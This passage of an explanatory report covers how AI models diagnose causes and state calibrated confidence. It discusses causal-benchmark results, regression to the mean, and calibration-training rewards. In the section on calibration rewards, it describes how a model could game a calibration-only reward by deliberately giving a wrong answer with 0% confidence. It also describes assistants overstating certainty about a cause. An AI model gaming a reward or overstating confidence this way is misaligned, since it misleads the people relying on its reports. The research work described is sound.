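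In one simulated greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, while the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall stops the plants from absorbing a micronutrient and damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys, signals that move with the yield because of a confounder, here the group in which the crops were planted.

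The score for a fix is the share of the best possible improvement that it achieves:

$$B = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{output with the fix} - \text{output with no action}}{\text{output with the best fix} - \text{output with no action}}\right)$$

A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the best fix raises the typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week, so a passing fix must reach roughly 1,005.

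In its explanation, the agent must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the decoys, and say whether each control that acts on the cause helps or harms. It passes if its average score across these items is at least 0.8. In a world with one such control, and with everything else correct, an agent that missed one of two decoys would pass with 0.83, but one that named the wrong signal would fail with 0.67.

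Averaged over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The other nine models ran once. Across the first runs of all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. The two GPT-6 models correctly explained more than 80% of their working fixes, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 43%.

Each world has one of nine causal structures, chosen so that a fix based on correlations alone would fail. The last three columns give the percentage of worlds that each model fixed, whether or not it explained them.

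| Structure | What can mislead the agent | What a working fix needs | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal moves with output without affecting it | A change to an earlier setting in the chain | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | Comparing interventions instead of records | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounded reversal | The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | Moving it the other way | 56 | 39 | 38 |
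| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | Finding that setting and the right dose | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| Surrogate trap | A control raises reported output but not true output | Ignoring that control | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | A dose in between | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 6 | 0 | 2 |
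| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Using them together | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating only the right subgroup, and fixing a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, and GPT-6 Astra's 6% was one success in 18 attempts. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. The website's lost clicks may also have two causes, and an assistant that stopped at the first one it could support with evidence would miss the other.

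Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. However, it was poor at stating the mechanism and never fixed a world with two independent causes. A system can therefore fix many worlds by trial and error, with little understanding of the cause.

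The procedure had an advantage, though, because it kept all its data in memory. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, unless they reloaded earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its fix rate rose to 65%, from 50% in its first run.

The main comparison uses only 54 worlds, six for each structure (the Claude Opus 5.5 column in the table comes from a larger set of 540). In three runs on the same worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol passed both checks 43%, 22% and 31% of the time, so its gap to GPT-6 Astra could partly be chance. The worlds are also synthetic, with no measurement errors or changes over time, both of which matter for search traffic. The researchers assigned causal roles at random so that knowledge of the subject wouldn't help, but an assistant advising the website's owner can use what it knows about search engines.

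### Working out what each cause predicts

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A change elsewhere in a network can compensate for the fault, just as better page titles could win back clicks that the website had lost to falling demand.

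The agents usually had evidence that could have corrected them. In 43 of the study's 60 networks, an experiment could rule out at least one wrong explanation that fitted the first observations. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on those networks, yet reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

To find out why, the researchers gave seven models complete records of earlier investigations. When the records came with two possible causes and the predicted result of every experiment under each one, the models chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose it 51% to 74% of the time.

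An assistant could therefore help by saying what each explanation predicts before the owner runs a check. If the new text was to blame, randomly chosen guides that get their old text back should gain clicks compared with the others. If demand or a ranking update was to blame, both groups should change by about the same proportion. Restoring every guide and counting total clicks would be easier, but it wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because clicks could rise under any of them.

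### Why recovery does not prove the cause

People tend to act when results are unusually bad, and such results are often followed by better ones even if nobody does anything. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that researchers are likely to mistake it for a treatment effect in studies without a control group.

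Suppose the website's long-run average is 9,200 clicks a week, and the correlation between one count and the next is 0.4. After a week with 8,000 clicks, the expected next count is

$$9{,}200 + 0.4 \times (8{,}000 - 9{,}200) = 8{,}720$$

The site would regain 720 clicks on average without any action. An owner who had just restored the old guides could easily credit them with the whole increase.

Companies can make the same mistake when they measure their own products. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a vendor that enrols patients who had a heart attack or similar event the year before, then compares their medical costs with the costs from that year. Costs would normally fall after such an event anyway, so the vendor is likely to overstate its savings.

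Recovery is still some evidence that the rewrite was to blame. Suppose that after the owner restores the old text, clicks have an 80% chance of recovering if the rewrite was to blame and a 50% chance if something else was. A recovery would then raise the probability that the rewrite was to blame from 43% to about 55%. An assistant that announced "restoring the guides fixed it, so the rewrite was the problem" would be treating a 55% probability as certainty, and the owner might then avoid useful rewrites in future.

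Restoring a random half of the guides accounts for regression to the mean better than restoring all of them, because both halves should regress about equally.

### A recommendation for the owner

With only the two totals and the date of the rewrite, an assistant could write:

> How much work would it be to restore the guides, and have the new ones brought any other benefits? If it's a few minutes' work and you'd lose nothing, I'd restore them now and keep a copy of the new text. Otherwise, I'd check Google Trends and your search positions first, because although the rewrite is the most likely single cause, it's slightly more likely than not that something else was responsible. If fewer people searched and your positions held, I'd keep the new guides. If your positions dropped, I'd restore 20 guides chosen at random and see whether they recover more than the other 20.

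## How can models be trained and tested to match their claims to the evidence?

An assistant that tells the website's owner "it's slightly more likely than not that something else was responsible" needs a roughly accurate probability that the rewrite caused the fall in clicks. Developers can train a model to state better probabilities, or build a system around the model that checks its claims. Most of the training methods need questions with known answers, but the cause of a fall in clicks is rarely known.

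### Rewarding a model for stating the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely in future. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the squared gap between that confidence and the result:

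$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns most by stating the true probability. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to choose the best answer. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

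| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With the usual reward, the average would be 0.60 in every row. In the website's case, given the timing of the fall, there was a 43% chance that the rewrite was the cause and a 26% chance that lower demand was. The model would do best to name the rewrite with 43% confidence, for an average reward of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for naming demand with 26% confidence. But the reward covers only one answer and its confidence, so the model gains nothing by mentioning that demand was also a serious possibility.

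If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out this risk in earlier methods. They also show that some proper scores other than the Brier score would not prevent it, even when combined with a reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and is given with 60% confidence earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

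They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
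| | Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Reward with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the usual reward had a Brier score of 0.37, which equals its error rate and is the score it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the score to 0.21. Always stating 62.1% confidence would have given about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering the average confidence, and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the calibration error of the model trained with the penalty was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, though still less than half that of the model trained with the usual reward.

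The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When the model trained with the usual reward was told to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in competing answers to the same question, which should total no more than 1. Across repeated samples, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other question sets. An assistant with this fault might say in one reply that it is 70% confident the rewrite was to blame, and in the next that it is 60% confident the cause was lower demand. None of the tests included questions about why a particular event had happened.

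### Why the reward may not teach discrimination

A model can only learn from the confidence levels it tries. Wang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B rarely stated low confidence, trained it with this same reward. They trace its lack of progress in discrimination to this narrow range. In their analysis, the push that training gives to a confidence level i is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where π is how often the model states that level, u is the average reward it earns there and ū is the average across all levels. A level that the model hardly ever states gets almost no push, however good it would be.

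Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, but states 90% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other two. Stating 40% would earn 0.25 more reward on average, but training would push the model towards it with a strength of only 0.02 × 0.245, or about 0.005. The push would be about 13 times as strong if the model stated the two levels equally often. With 32 attempts per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, there is a 52% chance that the model never states 40%.

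Wang and colleagues propose an extra stage called CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers pick equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns to state the target confidence for all of these examples, but learns the reasoning only from the right answers, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

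Adding this stage reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight maths tests and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight sets of more general questions, calibration error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. On unfamiliar material, the extra stage therefore improved calibration more than discrimination.

The problem may also be less severe than it appears from the training curves. AUROC did not rise during reinforcement learning, but on the eight maths tests the model trained without the extra stage had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model. It had evidently become somewhat better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

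Wang and colleagues also compared ways of stating confidence. Without the extra stage, a model trained to say "low", "medium" or "high" had an AUROC of 0.736 on the maths tests, while one that gave percentages to the nearest point had an AUROC of 0.818. Some of this gap is unavoidable because three labels produce many ties. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to use words might do better to train it with numbers and convert them to words afterwards.

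### Training the wording

In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed rewarding text that lets a reader make calibrated forecasts. The website's owner might read an assistant's explanation and then forecast whether clicks would recover after restoring the old guides. An explanation that made the owner too sure would earn a low reward. This helps with causal advice because the owner can see whether clicks recover even if the cause remains unknown. But the method would also reward an explanation that led to a correct forecast for the wrong reason.

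*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model for faithful calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The model writes several answers to each question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The researchers treat agreement among the answers as the model's internal confidence and reward scores that match it. They also reward correct answers, scores that match the facts and the right format.

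The new part is that the model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Suppose four of the five scores in an answer match its internal confidence, so the true level is 0.8, and the model predicts F. The accuracy of this prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F - 0.8)^2$$

If the answer's scores are more faithful than average, training multiplies that part of its advantage over the other answers by 1 + Z. A prediction of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a prediction of 0.3 gives 1.75. The model therefore learns slightly more from good answers when it also predicts their quality accurately.

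Another model then replaces the scores with hedges that fit the context. Developers can change the hedging style without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaged it over ten sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the self-prediction | After rewriting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
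| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The 63% improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning that the researchers highlight is for Qwen3-8B. Llama improved by 9%, and its internal confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both with prompts designed to help them.

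These tests mostly cover factual knowledge and maths, not the diagnosis of past events. Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can also be wrong. The rewards for accuracy and factual calibration could correct this, but only if someone knew the true causes of enough similar cases.

A developer can also adjust the wording without training the model at all. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

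1. Estimate confidence in the answer, for example from the share of 20 sampled answers that have the same meaning.
2. Correct the estimate, using a formula fitted to earlier answers that people or models have marked right or wrong.
3. Look up hedges that readers would interpret as roughly the corrected probability.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

The correction has the form

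$$\text{corrected} = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{estimate}) + b\big)$$

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), σ reverses it, and w and b come from the earlier answers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, an estimate of 90% would become about 65%. People on average take "likely" to mean about that, so the rewritten answer might say "The rewrite is the likely cause."

With the sampling method in step 1, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% on three sets of questions, averaged over five models. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the reduction was 30–62%. But Yeh and colleagues used three small language models to estimate how readers would interpret the wording, so they didn't measure the effect on people directly. They checked these three models against human ratings separately.

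None of the three sets was about diagnosing causes. Like any recalibration, the method also can't supply discrimination that the first step lacks.

### Building checks into the system

A developer can instead require the system to keep observations and inferences in separate fields. For the website, "the guides lost 1,500 clicks a week" would go in the first and "the rewrite caused half of that loss" in the second. The system could then allow observations as plain statements but require supporting evidence for every inference.

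A second pass could check each causal claim against the data. If a draft attributed all 2,000 lost clicks to the rewrite, the check would show that 500 of them came from pages that weren't rewritten. The draft would then need either evidence that the rewrite harmed those pages too or a smaller claim. Ordinary software can do some of this, such as checking the arithmetic and confirming that the rewrite came before the fall in clicks. A second language model could check the rest, but it may accept the same wrong explanation, and it can't detect a ranking update from two weekly totals.

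*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system that combines these ideas to diagnose faults in driverless mining trucks. Its timeline of each incident separates measurements from interpretations. Every hypothesis must make a single causal claim that evidence could disprove, and list the supporting evidence, the claim's predictions and any open questions. It must also list evidence against the claim or state that the analyst found none. A separate model then compares the hypotheses, because the researchers don't trust the analysts' own confidence.

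They tested the system on 12 past incidents with known repairs and compared it with a single AI agent that had the same model and tools. The system included the faulty file in its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, and the single agent in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. With only 12 incidents, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

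One incident shows how the separation can help. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that it should have treated as a drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who reported the fault had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory. An analyst that had not seen the theory worked out that the extra speed had switched off the search for undrivable ground, which hid the edge.

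However, the system ranked that hypothesis only third, partly because no other analyst had proposed it. In another incident, only the analyst assigned to test the reporter's theory found the right cause, so discarding the theory would also have been a mistake. An assistant could likewise test the owner's suspicion about the rewrite alongside explanations developed without it.

A ranking doesn't show how likely the top-ranked hypothesis is to be correct. Across all 36 hypotheses the experts rated, the correlation between the system's scores and the experts' ratings was 0.02. The researchers intended the scores only to order hypotheses within one incident, so an assistant that used such scores as confidence levels would mislead the owner.

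Wang and Zhang describe a prompting method that could supply probabilities for a list of causes. The model gives several candidate answers and "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. For the website, it might assign 60% to demand, 15% to the rewrite, 10% to a ranking update, 5% to a measurement error and 10% to something else. The format prevents the inconsistency that Damani and colleagues found, but the numbers could still be wrong. When Wang and Zhang compared 24 ways to estimate uncertainty, none was best in every setting, although methods that compare candidate answers generally did well. Those tests also used question answering, not diagnosis.

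### Scoring a claim when nobody knows the cause

The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* can be computed only if someone marks each answer right or wrong. This is seldom possible for a real fall in traffic, even if the clicks later recover.

Training on people's guesses could make a model's calibration worse. Suppose consultants blame the latest change to the site for 80% of traffic falls, when it causes only 40%. A model trained on their verdicts would score best by blaming the latest change with 80% confidence. It would look perfectly calibrated when tested against those verdicts, but it would be wrong about the actual cause 60% of the time.

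Random mistakes in the verdicts cause a different problem. If one in five is wrong at random, a model that could justifiably be 95% sure would learn to state

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

It would be too cautious in exactly the cases with the strongest evidence.

Researchers can avoid guessing at causes by building simulated worlds where the causes are known, as in ACED and the gene-network study. They can create thousands of cases, enough to measure calibration as well as accuracy. However, the right confidence depends on how common each cause is. Suppose a site change causes half of the falls in a simulation but only a fifth of real ones. Evidence that is four times as likely if the change caused the fall as if it did not would justify 80% confidence in the simulation but only 50% in reality. A model that learned its confidence levels in the simulation would be overconfident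 when advising real site owners.

Researchers can test models on past randomised experiments, which provide real data and a trustworthy estimate of the effect. In the experiment that Brodersen and colleagues used, an advertising campaign ran in 95 regions chosen at random from 190. Researchers could show a model only the visits from those 95 regions before and after the campaign, ask how much of the change the campaign caused, and compare its answer with the experiment's estimate of 84,700 extra clicks.

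This would test whether the model allows for other causes when it lacks a comparison group. But it would not reproduce cases where an owner rewrites pages because they are already declining. Researchers could add that problem by giving the model a badly chosen comparison group, while still using the randomised result as the correct answer. They would need experiments the model could not have read about in training. The answers would also cover only causes that someone had been able to test, which excludes most ranking updates.

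Expert judgement can be used for almost any case, because experts only need to say what the evidence supports, without knowing the cause, but it may be unreliable. In the vehicle-software study, two engineers rated the system's three main hypotheses for each of 12 incidents. One found an acceptable explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4. They agreed on 7 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance at those acceptance rates. Both engineers could see the actual repair, and experts without that information might disagree even more.

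The more lenient engineer accepted everything that the stricter one did, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how complete an explanation had to be. Clearer marking rules might reduce that disagreement. Asking experts which of two answers fits the evidence better might also work better than asking whether one answer is good enough.

The study also shows that checking whether a system found the repaired code, though easier than having experts judge its explanation, can mislead. In three incidents, the system found a file or module that engineers had changed in the repair, but neither expert accepted its explanation. In a fourth, both experts accepted an explanation that identified none of the right places in the code. Similarly, an assistant could correctly name the rewrite as the cause of some lost clicks but give the wrong reason, such as unclear text when the real problem was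 the new page addresses.

I would use simulations to test whether a model can reason from evidence to a cause, and experiments withheld from the model to test whether its confidence is right on real data. Experts are most useful for catching claims that go beyond the evidence.

### Does confidence move when the evidence changes?

Researchers could also test a model on pairs of cases that differ only in the strength of the evidence. They would show the model the same fall in traffic twice, first with weak evidence and then with strong, and ask each time how likely it is that the rewrite caused it. The test would work even if nobody knew the true cause, as long as researchers agreed on how far the added evidence should change the probability.

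For example, the weak version could contain the two totals and the date of the rewrite, which justified 43%. The strong version could add the result of restoring 20 of the 40 guides, chosen at random. Suppose this test gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the rewrite was to blame. If the restored guides recover and the others don't, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.43 \times 0.95}{0.43 \times 0.95 + 0.57 \times 0.05} \approx 93\%$$

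If both groups change alike, it falls to about 4%. The table compares these figures with the answers of two invented assistants.

| Evidence | Justified probability | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two totals and the date | 43% | 90% | 35% |
| The same, and only the restored guides recover | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| The same, and both groups change alike | 4% | 85% | 10% |

If researchers used only the second row, the first assistant would look better, because its 95% is closer to 93% than the second assistant's 85% is. But in the other rows, the first assistant is nearly as sure, whatever the evidence shows. The second assistant's confidence moves in the right direction and by a large amount, though it isn't exactly right in any row.

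Researchers can measure the movement using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence should multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the restored guides' recovery should multiply them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The first assistant's odds rise by a factor of only 2.1, from 9 to 19, while the second's rise by a factor of about 11, from 0.54 to 5.7. This measure doesn't depend on the starting probability, so researchers can use it even if they disagree about the 43%.

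A model might become more confident just because the second version is longer, so researchers should include a version with extra details irrelevant to the cause, such as how many people work on the site, and check that the model's confidence stays the same. They should also test each version in a new conversation, because a model given them together could infer that its answer was supposed to change. A model could still pass while being badly calibrated, for instance by moving from 5% to 50%, which also multiplies the odds by 19.

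Published studies have used parts of this design. Zhu and colleagues showed models the same student's day with three different amounts of evidence. They scored how far the explanations went beyond the evidence, but didn't measure how the stated probability of one cause changed. Extra data about a day also isn't necessarily strong evidence about why the day went as it did.

Damani and colleagues included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of their training questions, one in another third and neither in the rest. Each question appeared in only one of these versions, and the HotpotQA results in the table above come from questions with both paragraphs. Giving a model all three versions of each question would show whether its confidence falls as evidence is removed, but only for factual questions.

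Researchers could run the same test for causes in a simulated world. Because they know how the simulation generates its data, they could calculate the probability justified by each set of evidence without first having to agree on a figure such as 95%.
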